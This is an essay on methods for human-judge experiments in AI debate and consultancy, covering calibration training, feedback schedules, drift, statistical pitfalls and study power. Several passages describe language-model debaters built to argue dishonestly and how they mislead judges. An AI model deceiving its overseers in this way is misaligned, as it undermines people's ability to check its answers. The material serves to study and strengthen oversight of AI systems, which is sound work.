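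The record helps only if the verified items are as hard as the open ones, and often they won't be, because researchers tend to have answers to the questions that experts could settle quickly. Suppose a judge always says 90% and is right on 90% of the verified items but only 70% of the open ones. Her summary shows perfect calibration, so she keeps saying 90% and remains 20 points overconfident on the open items, whose answers the researchers need. The inflation experiments suggest that she wouldn't correct for this herself, since feedback there left people as insensitive to difficulty as before.

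If researchers pick check items because earlier judges got them wrong, the opposite bias arises, which would make the judge too cautious about the open items.

When answers are expensive but obtainable, researchers can avoid both errors by choosing the check items at random. They could draw 20 of 200 open debates before anyone judges them and pay experts to establish the answers. Those 20 would be as hard on average as the other 180, but they are too few for a reliable record, so it is best to pool several rounds before showing judges their records. Judges also mustn't be able to recognise the check items, or they will take more care over them than over the rest. This could happen if the experts tidied up the wording, for instance.

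Researchers cannot check a random sample of answers to questions that no expert can settle. They have to verify answers to easier or older questions instead, and they cannot directly measure how far a judge's record on those differs from her record on the unsettled ones. They can at least sort the verified questions by difficulty and see whether her overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. If it does, telling her that she is well calibrated on average would encourage her to trust her judgment too much on the hardest questions.

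## Training judges before the measured phase

Researchers who have few verified answers can use them to train judges before the measured phase. They give judges full feedback on practice items, check who has learned the task, and then stop all feedback before collecting the judgments they will report. This gives judges a chance to correct their worst mistakes, and the researchers can still measure how they judge without feedback.

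This compromise involves five decisions: which items to train on, what to show, how to check that judges qualify, when to stop feedback, and how to detect later changes in the judges. Khan and colleagues, whose judges assessed debates between language models, describe their choices in enough detail to follow.

### From practice to measurement

Khan and colleagues trained their judges for a week on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and kept harder questions about science fiction stories for the main experiments. They chose this split because they wanted oversight methods that carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions with unknown answers. The split is realistic wherever experts can verify only the easy cases, but it means that judges practise on easier questions than they will later judge.

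The format of the training items also matters. The judges had six practice questions for each of four formats: debate and consultancy, each with and without the judge being able to ask questions. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges' Brier scores before they read any arguments were almost the same for debate (0.272) and consultancy (0.266). After they read the arguments, the score was much worse for consultancy than for debate. A judge who had practised only on debates would not have learned how badly a single consultant can mislead her.

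During the training week, the judges saw the correct answer after each question. They then spent a second week on 24 hard questions without being shown the answers. To decide whom to keep after that week, the researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality. When they later checked the answer key, they found that accuracy would have ranked the judges in much the same way as agreement did.

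A designer who prefers to select judges by accuracy needs a reasonably long test. If each question has two possible answers and the pass mark is 8 out of 10, someone who guesses has about a 5% chance of passing, and a judge who is right 80% of the time has a 32% chance of failing. With a pass mark of 17 out of 24, these chances fall to 3% and 9%.

Selecting judges by their test accuracy also makes the chosen judges look more accurate than they are. Suppose 30 judges are each right 80% of the time. On a test of 24 questions, luck alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the best 21 will average about 84%. Telling those judges their scores teaches them to be overconfident by about 4 points on average. Researchers should therefore warn judges that their qualifying scores may be inflated, or give them scores from fresh items instead.

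Khan and colleagues then permanently stopped showing judges the answers. Their main test began on 20 December 2023, almost seven weeks after the judges had last seen the answer to a debate question. In between, the judges worked through the earlier experimental batches without feedback, so the test measured what they still remembered from training.

### Calibration training in an afternoon

Twenty-four debates are too few to teach a judge how often she is right at each level of confidence. Calibration training instead uses quick questions, usually on general knowledge, so that she can answer dozens of them. Software has made this training easy to provide. For example, *New web app for calibration training* (Muehlhauser, 2018) announced a training app released by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

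*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) studied 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took under 30 minutes. It modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so the gains suggest that some of it carried over to football.

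The evidence comes from a matching analysis, which compares people who are alike on the characteristics the researchers measured. It can't rule out the influence of differences they didn't measure, such as how closely someone follows the sport. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the results a proof of concept and ask for further evaluation.

Martin and Mandel ran two much larger experiments and found no benefit. They had tried to make the score easier to learn from by using the Practical scoring rule, a version of the logarithmic score designed to be more intuitive. Greenberg had argued that a scoring rule used for training needs to be more than proper. That seems right, but a more intuitive score was evidently not enough on its own.

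A longer course had a clearer effect, though not quite the one its designers intended. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. During the course, each analyst answered 100 true-or-false questions, stating their confidence in each answer, and gave 100 ranges for numbers such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. They were supposed to be 90% sure that each range contained the true number. After each of six tests, they saw the correct answers and their own record.

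The course also taught two techniques. In the *equivalent bet test*, an analyst who says she is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if her answer is right, and the other gives her an 80% chance of winning $1,000 by spinning a wheel. If she would rather spin the wheel, 80% is too high, and if she would rather bet on her answer, it is too low. In a *premortem*, she assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts.

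Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 range questions and 20 true-or-false questions about city populations. They were overconfident on the ranges at first, and their calibration improved a great deal. On the true-or-false questions, they started out underconfident and became more underconfident. An analyst's improvement on one type did not predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence, without making analysts better at telling how much confidence an answer deserved. That fits the teaching material, which covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence.

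Averaged over both types of question, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the final average was close to zero because opposite errors cancelled out. The published averages imply that after the course, analysts were still overconfident by at least about 14 points on the ranges and underconfident by at least about 12 on the true-or-false questions.

The experiment had no control group, so we don't know how taking a second test would by itself have affected the results. Accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 80% to 76%, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the second set was harder, some loss of confidence would have been appropriate. But the researchers had matched the two sets for difficulty using an earlier group's answers, and underconfidence increased even after allowing for the lower accuracy.

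This matters for debate studies because a debate verdict is also a choice between two answers. In human debates, the New York judges were underconfident when their stated confidence was below 90%, and they were overconfident at the top of the scale. A course that lowers everyone's confidence could have reduced the overconfidence but made the underconfidence worse.

Khan and colleagues also gave their judges calibration training. After the judges misunderstood the quadratic score, the researchers removed it, told them to aim for well-calibrated confidence, and had them all complete a calibration game from the forecasting website Metaculus. The game took one to two hours, paid at the judges' usual $35 an hour. Every judge completed it before the main experiments, so there was no comparison group to show its effect. The judges were later underconfident in debates. The game may have taught them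 caution, as the commercial course seems to have done with the analysts, but the 95% limit on their scale is at least as good an explanation.

### An hour of lessons on forecasting

The geopolitical tournaments offer stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to training or no training. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that the training never took more than an hour. Its probability lessons covered how to start from the frequency of similar past events, how to update on new evidence, when to average several estimates, and which biases to expect. Later versions added short quizzes and lessons on politics.

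The table gives mean Brier scores on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2.

| Year and training | No training | Training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, with politics added | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, with politics added | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Trained forecasters outperformed untrained ones at the start and end of each tournament, so the benefit of an hour's training lasted about nine months. But all forecasters could see their score and rank throughout. The experiment therefore tested training followed by feedback, and a judge who gets no feedback after training might not keep the benefit as long.

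Lowering average confidence can explain only a little of the improvement. In the analysis by Moore and colleagues, training reduced overconfidence among people forecasting alone from 4.3 to 2.0 points. If every two-way forecast were overconfident by these amounts, the reduction would improve the score by about 0.003 on this scale, compared with gains of 0.02 to 0.05 in the table. Errors at different confidence levels can cancel in the average, so better calibration may have contributed more. Still, much of the gain probably came from forecasters knowing better what would happen.

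It's also unclear which lessons worked. In the first year, scenario training taught forecasters to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, and it helped as much as the probability lessons. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the principles they had used. Those who said they had compared the question with similar past events made more accurate forecasts, but those who cited the political principles did not, overall. However, forecasters chose which boxes to tick, and they may have used comparisons where good ones were easy to find.

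For a debate study, the equivalent of these lessons would be an hour on how to weigh quotations and spot an unanswered objection. That might make judges right more often, but the researchers would still have to check whether the judges' confidence had risen to match their accuracy.

### How other fields train raters

Managers who rate employees face a related problem, since two of them can watch the same meeting and disagree about how well someone led it. *Frame-of-reference training* gives them a shared standard. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, a trainer explains what each score on the scale means, with examples of behaviour. The raters then watch a practice video, rate it and discuss their ratings. The trainer then reveals the target score agreed on by experts and explains the reasons for it.

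*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis and concluded that the method improves rating accuracy, which generally means closeness to the experts' scores. Suppose two raters each match the experts on 8 videos out of 10, but one feels 80% sure each time and the other feels certain. They are equally accurate by this measure, although the second is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

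*Rater training* reports an experiment that tested the parts of a training session separately against a control group. Making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The lessons increased agreement among raters but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Designers with limited training time might therefore do better to use it for practice and feedback than for explanation. The result is also a reason not to treat rising agreement as proof that training has worked.

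Frame-of-reference training doesn't always help. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or none, then had them assess trainees stitching and tying knots. Training had no significant effect on the four assessment tools. With about 23 surgeons in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so it may have missed a modest benefit.

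Organisations that mark essays and language tests can also send each examiner a report on her marking. Suppose the agreed scores for four essays are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and she gives them 3, 5, 5 and 7. Her report says that she is half a point too harsh on average. If she adds half a point to every score, her average will be right, but she will be half a point out on every essay. The average doesn't show her which essays she misjudged, and a calibration summary has the same limitation.

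In crowd work, where platforms pay many people for small online tasks, requesters often use questions with known answers. A worker may have to pass a quiz of these questions first, then answer more of them hidden among the paid ones. Requesters can use the questions to train workers by explaining each mistake, or only to monitor them by keeping score.

These methods measure different things, and only calibration training is directly about confidence:

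| Method | What people learn | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference training | What each score means | Closeness to expert scores, or agreement between raters |
| Reports to examiners | Whether they mark too harshly or leniently | Difference from agreed scores or from other examiners |
| Known-answer questions | Which answers were wrong, if anyone tells them | Share correct |
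| Calibration training | How often they are right at each confidence level | Stated confidence against the share correct |

Adding a confidence rating to a known-answer question is easy, and lets a designer measure calibration as well.

### Watching for drift after feedback stops

Judges' standards can shift gradually once nobody corrects them, which researchers call *drift*. Judges may grow careless, or become more certain just because the task is familiar. In the inflation experiment, people who never saw the true figures became more confident as they worked through 20 countries, but not more accurate.

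Supervisors of live essay scoring can check for drift by slipping in essays with agreed scores, and can warn an examiner whose marks have moved. Correcting her immediately makes sense because the purpose is fair marks for the students. In a study of judges without an answer key, the same warning would give a judge new feedback in the middle of the measured phase. Researchers should record the results of hidden check items but not share them with the judges until data collection ends.

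Detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 250 answers to check items from the early part of the phase and another 250 from the late part. No single judge could supply that many, but 20 judges could if each answered about 13 check items in each part. Because the answers are pooled, the comparison shows drift in the group, not in any one judge.

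A change in confidence is easier to detect than a change in accuracy, because it doesn't require known answers. If confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points across items, about 140 answers from each part are enough to detect a rise of 5 points. Researchers have to randomise the order of the items, or they may mistake a run of easy debates for growing confidence. If confidence rises and accuracy on the check items doesn't, the judges are becoming overconfident.

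Randomisation also protects comparisons from drift in the judges. Khan and colleagues shuffled the order of questions and rotated which judge saw which question in which format, so any drift should have affected debate and consultancy about equally. In their successive experiments, accuracy in debates without judge interaction stayed between 86% and 92%. However, the questions and debating models changed between batches, so we can't tell from these figures whether the judges changed too.

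If judges need a reminder during a long study, researchers can schedule one for everyone at the same point and report the results before and after it separately. If they retrain only the judges whose performance drops, they will be comparing judges with different amounts of feedback.

### When judges train on easy items

Training can leave judges well calibrated on the practice items but badly calibrated on the real ones. Suppose a judge can tell only whether she feels sure or unsure. On easy practice debates, she feels sure 60% of the time, and she is right 95% of the time when sure and 75% of the time when unsure. After plenty of feedback, she learns to report those two percentages as her confidence, which makes her perfectly calibrated on these debates.

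Then she moves to hard debates, where better liars argue for the wrong answers. She feels sure only 40% of the time, but she is right in just 80% of those debates, and in 55% of the others. Nobody tells her, so she keeps saying 95% and 75%. Her mean confidence is

$$0.4(95\%) + 0.6(75\%) = 83\% ,$$

while her accuracy is

$$0.4(80\%) + 0.6(55\%) = 65\% .$$

She feels unsure more often, so her confidence has dropped by 4 points, but her accuracy has dropped by 22, which leaves her overconfident by 18 points. The table also includes judges who trained on hard debates or on an equal mix.

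| Trained on | Says when sure / unsure | Overconfidence on easy debates | Overconfidence on hard debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% / 75% | 0 | +18 points |
| Hard | 80% / 55% | −17 points | 0 |
| Equal mix | 89% / 63% | −8 points | +8 points |

Mixing the items roughly halves the worst error. The rest remains because this judge can't tell an easy debate from a hard one. To remove it, she would have to learn to recognise difficulty, which people who completed the 1980 calibration training mostly had not learned to do.

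Khan and colleagues trained their judges on easy questions, yet the judges were underconfident in debates on hard ones. This doesn't refute the example, because the judges also played the calibration game and could not report confidence above 95%. They were also right 88% of the time, so these debates may not have felt much harder to them than the practice ones.

A designer can test for the problem in a pilot. She sorts verified items into easy and hard by how accurately people outside the pilot judge them, then randomly assigns new judges to train on easy items, hard items or a mix. Each group gets the same number of results. Everyone then judges the same new items of both kinds, in random order and without feedback, and the designer calculates overconfidence separately for each kind. A single average would be misleading because opposite errors can cancel, as they do in the table for the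 judge with mixed training, who scores zero over an equal number of easy and hard debates.

If 20 judges in a group each judged 10 hard debates, the share they got right would have a standard error of about 3 points, or somewhat more if judges differ in skill, so an 18-point gap would be obvious. Adding a group that practises just as long but sees no results would show how much of any improvement comes from the feedback.

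The pilot should also include some items on which untrained judges are underconfident. If training only makes people more cautious, their calibration will get worse on those items, as the intelligence analysts' calibration did on true-or-false questions. Judges who have learned how much confidence an answer deserves should become more confident on those items and less confident on items where they had been too sure.

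## What else judges learn from feedback, and how to keep it out of the results

Feedback can also raise judges' accuracy without making them better at judging debates. Suppose the correct answer is A in 70% of the practice debates. A judge who recognises the right answer in half of the debates and guesses at random in the rest is right 75% of the time. After enough feedback, she notices that A is usually correct and starts choosing it whenever she is unsure, which raises her accuracy to 85%.

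In the measured phase, the correct answer is A only half the time, so her accuracy drops back to 75%. If she still reports 70% confidence whenever she guesses, because guessing A used to be right that often, she is overconfident by 20 points on half of the debates. A researcher who looked only at the practice results would think that feedback had made her a better judge.

### Counting what is left

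In consultancy, a judge can gain the same kind of advantage by keeping track of how many consultants were honest. A researcher might give every judge ten honest consultants and ten dishonest ones, so that everyone faces the same task. If a judge knows this and sees each result, then once she has met all ten honest consultants, she knows that the rest are arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who never read a transcript and always guessed whichever type had more left would be right 62% of the time.

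Khan and colleagues prevented this by choosing each consultant's side at random, without balancing the sides for each judge. They pointed out that a judge could keep track of the sides even without seeing the answers. If she knows that half of the consultants are dishonest and has agreed with the first several, she has a reason to distrust the next one.

The disadvantage is that some judges get an uneven mix. With 20 consultancies each, about one judge in nine gets a split of 14 to 6 or worse. A judge who is right 95% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones has an expected accuracy of 77.5% on an even mix, but 84.5% with 14 honest consultants and 6 dishonest ones. Khan and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy separately for the two types and averaged the results, which removes the effect of the mix. Researchers have to treat confidence the same way,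 or a judge who happened to get mostly honest consultants will look less overconfident than she is.

Randomizing the sides doesn't prevent the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a random process has to even itself out soon. After four honest consultants in a row, a judge may feel that a dishonest one is due, although the chance is still 50%. Feedback could make this worse by showing her the real runs. About three in four random sequences of 40 items have a run of at least five on the same side.

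How often debate judges commit this fallacy is unknown, but researchers can easily check if they randomise whether A or B is correct. The last correct answer then doesn't help predict the next one, so judges should choose A equally often after debates where A was correct and debates where B was. If judges who see results choose A in 45% of debates after A was correct and 55% after B was correct, earlier results are affecting their verdicts. For judges who don't see results, researchers can use the judge's previous verdict instead of the previous correct answer. They then have to compare each judge only with herself, because a judge who favours A will often choose it regardless of her previous verdict.

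### Clues from other items

Feedback on one question can also reveal the answer to another. The QuALITY dataset has several questions about each story. If a judge learns from feedback on one question that a ship's engineer lied because he had sabotaged the engine, the judge can easily answer a later question about who sabotaged it.

Khan and colleagues never gave a human judge two questions about the same story. They needed this rule even without feedback, because the debaters' quotations reveal parts of the plot. The rule left them with 200 usable questions for all their experiments with people. AI judges don't remember earlier debates, so the researchers could use up to five questions per story with them.

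The debaters' habits are a harder case, because researchers may want judges to learn some of them. Spotting a clipped quotation is a useful skill against any debater. Other habits come only from how the researchers built the debaters. In some of Khan and colleagues' debates, a second model criticised each draft argument and the debater revised it. The debater defending the wrong answer was more likely to mention the critique in its revised argument. A judge who saw results could have learned that the word "critique" suggests a debater is defending the wrong answer, without getting better at weighing evidence. The researchers rejected arguments that contained the word.

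They also gave both debaters the same instructions, apart from the answer to defend, partly so that differences in behaviour wouldn't reveal the correct answer. They had tried giving the dishonest debater tips on deception, which made the AI judges more accurate, but usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer.

Identical instructions can't remove every habit of a particular model. The people who learned to recognise AI-generated Czech saw only passages by GPT-4o, so some of what they learned may not apply to other models. To test whether debate judges have learned something more general, researchers can add debates by a model the judges haven't seen before to the measured phase.

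### How far to trust an AI assistant

Judges who work with an AI assistant also learn from each result whether the assistant was right. They may then become more accurate by learning when to rely on it, without any improvement in their own judgment.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested what people do when they see many recommendations but no results. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 participants saw a photograph of a face and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then said which was more likely, over or under 21, and they could revise their answer. Participants got no right-or-wrong message after each round and learned only at the end whether one randomly chosen answer had won them a bonus.

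Their behaviour hardly changed over the 160 rounds. Neither their first answers nor their revised ones showed a significant trend in accuracy, although the trend for revised answers came close to significance ($p = 0.057$). They also changed their answers in much the same way throughout.

The participants didn't learn how accurate the assistant was either. It was right about 76% of the time, but the participants who were told nothing about its accuracy, about half of the total, estimated it at 67% on average after 160 recommendations. Their individual estimates were off by an average of 18 points. Someone who had seen whether each recommendation was right and kept count would have known the exact share.

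She might then have decided to follow the assistant every time. Participants were right in 62% of their first answers and 66% of their revised ones, so always following the advice would have added 10 points to their final accuracy. But knowing the assistant's accuracy may not be enough to persuade people to follow it. The other half of the participants read at the start that it was right about 76% of the time, and their revised answers were no more accurate than everyone else's. Afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at only 68%. Watching the assistant succeed round after round might have persuaded them more, but Kovach and colleagues didn't test this.

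An earlier study, *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), did give some people feedback before they worked with an AI. In its third experiment, 117 people read short profiles taken from census data and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The "AI" was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, so the findings are too dated to apply to today's assistants. Fifty-seven people first judged 20 profiles in a feedback session. After each profile they saw the correct answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their calibration. The other 60 skipped this session. Everyone then judged 20 profiles without feedback. For each profile, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and then gave a final answer.

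People who had received feedback were better calibrated in their first answers, but they were also more accurate. They had practised on 20 extra profiles and seen the correct answers, so they may have learned more about incomes than about their own confidence.

The feedback also affected how people used the AI. Those who received it made fewer mistakes than those who didn't when the AI's advice was correct, but no fewer when it was wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to side with whichever of the two was more confident. This helped when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but led to more mistakes when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

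A researcher who looked only at the final answers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from better use of the AI. Both teams avoided this problem by recording an answer before showing the AI's advice.

Asking judges whether feedback helped doesn't reliably show whether it did. In Ma and colleagues' second experiment, people who received no help with their confidence were worse calibrated than those who received feedback, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate.

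### When luck looks like learning

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied how people judge their overall performance in *Knowing About Knowing*. They gave 249 people four-option logic questions, with advice from an AI set up to be right on four of every six. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer in 32% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with it, compared with 53% for people whose estimate was exactly right.

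He and colleagues conclude that overestimating yourself leads you to rely too little on AI. That may be true, but relying too little on AI could also lead to overestimating yourself. The advice was better than most people's own answers, so ignoring it lowered their score, which made their estimate more likely to be too high.

About half of the participants then worked through four questions with the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes, while the rest did the same questions without seeing the answers. Everyone finished with six more questions. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then saw the answers, estimates of their own scores became more accurate. But those who had initially underestimated themselves did much worse on the final six questions. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done may have made these people feel superior to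 the AI.

Chance could produce the same pattern. In a large group of imaginary people who are each right 60% of the time and always estimate that they got four out of six, those who happened to get five or six right would count as underestimating themselves, and those who got three or fewer would count as overestimating. On the next six questions, both groups would again be right 60% of the time. The table compares these imaginary people, who learn nothing, with the real participants.

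| Measure, first six questions → last six | He and colleagues | People who learn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people who had underestimated themselves | 73% → 55% | 87% → 60% |
| Accuracy of people who had overestimated themselves | 46% → 51% | 42% → 60% |
| Average error in the estimate, in questions | 1.67 → 1.14 | 1.39 → 0.96 |

Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The average error falls by about a third in both columns because people whose first estimate happened to be right are left out. The apparent harm to people who had underestimated themselves could also be due to good luck at first that didn't last. To rule this out, researchers should compare them with people who misjudged their first score in the same way but saw no answers. Across all participants, seeing the answers had no significant effect on accuracy or use of the AI in the last six questions.

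Researchers who give extra feedback only to judges who did badly in the first round would face the same problem, because many of these judges would improve in the second round without any help.

### Why confidence has to come before the answer

A judge who learns she was right may remember being more confident than she was. If researchers ask how confident she was only after showing her the answer, they may be measuring her reaction to the result.

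The clearest evidence comes from research on eyewitnesses. In *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (2003), Wells, Olson and Charman showed students a one-minute video of a man on a roof dropping an object down an air shaft. They then told the students that the man had planted a bomb, and asked them to pick him out from six photographs. He wasn't in any of them, so all 253 witnesses were mistaken. The researchers randomly assigned the witnesses to be told that they had picked the right person, that they hadn't, or nothing.

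Witnesses who heard that they were right later recalled being more confident when they made their choice, having a better view of the man and paying closer attention. Hearing that they were wrong didn't distort witnesses' reports in this experiment, although it had lowered recalled confidence in earlier ones.

Wells and colleagues also varied the timing. Some witnesses got feedback and answered the questions immediately, some got feedback immediately and answered 48 hours later, and others got both after 48 hours. The delay made no difference, although the researchers had expected late feedback to do less damage because witnesses would have had time to form their own opinion of their choice. A researcher who forgot to ask judges for their confidence therefore can't fix the omission by waiting two days to send the results and then asking.

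An earlier experiment by Wells and Bradfield suggests that it helps to have witnesses reflect before they get feedback. When witnesses first spent three minutes thinking privately about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid, feedback had little effect on what they recalled. Wells and Bradfield's explanation is that witnesses usually don't form a clear opinion of their own confidence, so when asked about it later, they infer it from the feedback.

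A debate judge who has just typed "70%" has already formed an opinion, so she may be less easily influenced than a witness who never thought about it. Even if she is influenced, the researchers have her original number. Remembering a face is also quite different from weighing arguments, so the effect could be larger or smaller among debate judges.

The same rule applies to questions about the debate itself. The New York judges filled in their forms after seeing the correct answer, so their comments may be distorted even though their probabilities are not.

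### Safeguards, in the order they are needed

1. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should divide the items between practice and measurement by story, not by question. Forecasts about the same election or war should also stay together. If the study uses AI debaters, some of the measured debates should come from a model that judges haven't met.

2. The software should save the verdict, the confidence and every other rating before it shows a result or any AI advice, and judges should not be able to go back. Kovach and colleagues' participants couldn't return to an earlier answer.

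3. Researchers should draw the correct side for each item independently and not announce the overall share. Kovach and colleagues used equal numbers of people over and under 21 but didn't tell participants. If judges ask, researchers who draw each side independently can truthfully say that every item is a coin toss, because this doesn't help anyone count.

4. Every group should finish with the same block of items without feedback, after hearing the same thing about when results will arrive. During the earlier items, one group may have known more than another about the base rate, the debaters or its own record, so a fair comparison has to wait for the final block.

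5. In the analysis, researchers should calculate one overconfidence figure for each judge and compare judges, not individual answers. Forty answers from one overconfident judge aren't evidence about forty people. They should then compare early and late items within the final block, because a benefit that is gone after 20 items would otherwise look like a modest lasting one. Random assignment makes any other drift equally likely in every group.

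### A study of three schedules

With these safeguards, researchers could compare schedules for giving feedback. They could randomly assign 120 judges to three groups of 40 and have everyone judge the same 60 debates in three rounds of 20. The first group would see the correct answer immediately after judging each debate, the second would see the answers at the end of each round, and the third would see them only after the whole study. Everyone would then judge the same 40 new debates without feedback.

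How small a difference could this study detect? Assume that judges are right 75% of the time in the final block, and that their true overconfidence varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 10 points. A judge's measured overconfidence also depends on luck, because she answers only 40 items. In squared percentage points, luck adds a variance of $75 \times 25 / 40 = 46.9$. The standard deviation of measured overconfidence across judges is therefore

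$$\sqrt{10^2 + 46.9} = \sqrt{146.9} \approx 12.1 \text{ points}.$$

The difference between the averages of two groups of 40 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{146.9}{40} + \frac{146.9}{40}} \approx 2.71 \text{ points}.$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors, or

$$2.8 \times 2.71 \approx 7.6 \text{ points}.$$

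If judges who got feedback after every item end up 8 points less overconfident than those who got none, the study will probably detect the difference. The calculation behind this estimate ignores variation in a judge's confidence from item to item. If the standard deviation of that variation is 15 points, the smallest difference the study would probably detect is between 7.4 and 7.7 points, depending on how well a judge's confidence tracks her accuracy.

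A difference of 7.6 points is large compared with what feedback has achieved elsewhere. In the larger inflation experiment, for example, feedback cut overconfidence by 4 or 5 points. This study would have only a 38% chance of detecting a difference of 4.5 points, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the schedules work equally well. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 114 judges per group.

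The table shows what would make the study more sensitive. Each row changes one thing about the original design.

| Design | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 points |
| 80 final debates per judge instead of 40 | 7.0 points |
| 40 extra debates before any feedback, as a baseline | 6.4 points |
| 80 judges per group instead of 40 | 5.4 points |
| Judges who differ by 5 points instead of 10 | 5.3 points |

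Adding final debates helps least because it reduces only the variation due to luck. Even with an unlimited number, the smallest detectable difference would be 6.3 points, because judges differ from one another. Researchers who can add 40 debates per judge would do better to put them at the start, so that they can adjust for how overconfident each judge was before any feedback. The figure of 6.4 points assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a judge's true overconfidence at the start and at the end. If feedback or practice changed judges so much that the correlation fell below about 0.6, extra final debates would be the better choice.

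Choosing judges who resemble each other looks equally effective in the table, but the result would then apply only to people like them.

All three groups need to judge the same final debates. If each group got its own random set of 40, one set might be harder by chance. Suppose the share of judges who get a debate right varies between debates with a standard deviation of 15 points, and judges don't adjust their confidence to the difficulty. The smallest detectable difference would then rise to about 12 points, and recruiting more judges would do little to reduce it. Using the same debates removes this problem, although the result could still depend on which 40 the researchers chose.

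Comparing all three pairs of groups also makes it more likely that at least one difference will be significant by chance. A standard correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by three, raises the smallest detectable difference to 8.8 points. Researchers can avoid the correction by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as feedback after every item against feedback after every round.

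The original design requires 12,000 judgments. At 15 minutes each, they would take 3,000 hours and cost $105,000 at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid. Their experiments with people took a little over 1,000 hours. With 114 judges per group, the cost would approach $300,000. Researchers may therefore want to run the comparison first on shorter debates that take five minutes to judge, which would cut the cost to about $100,000.
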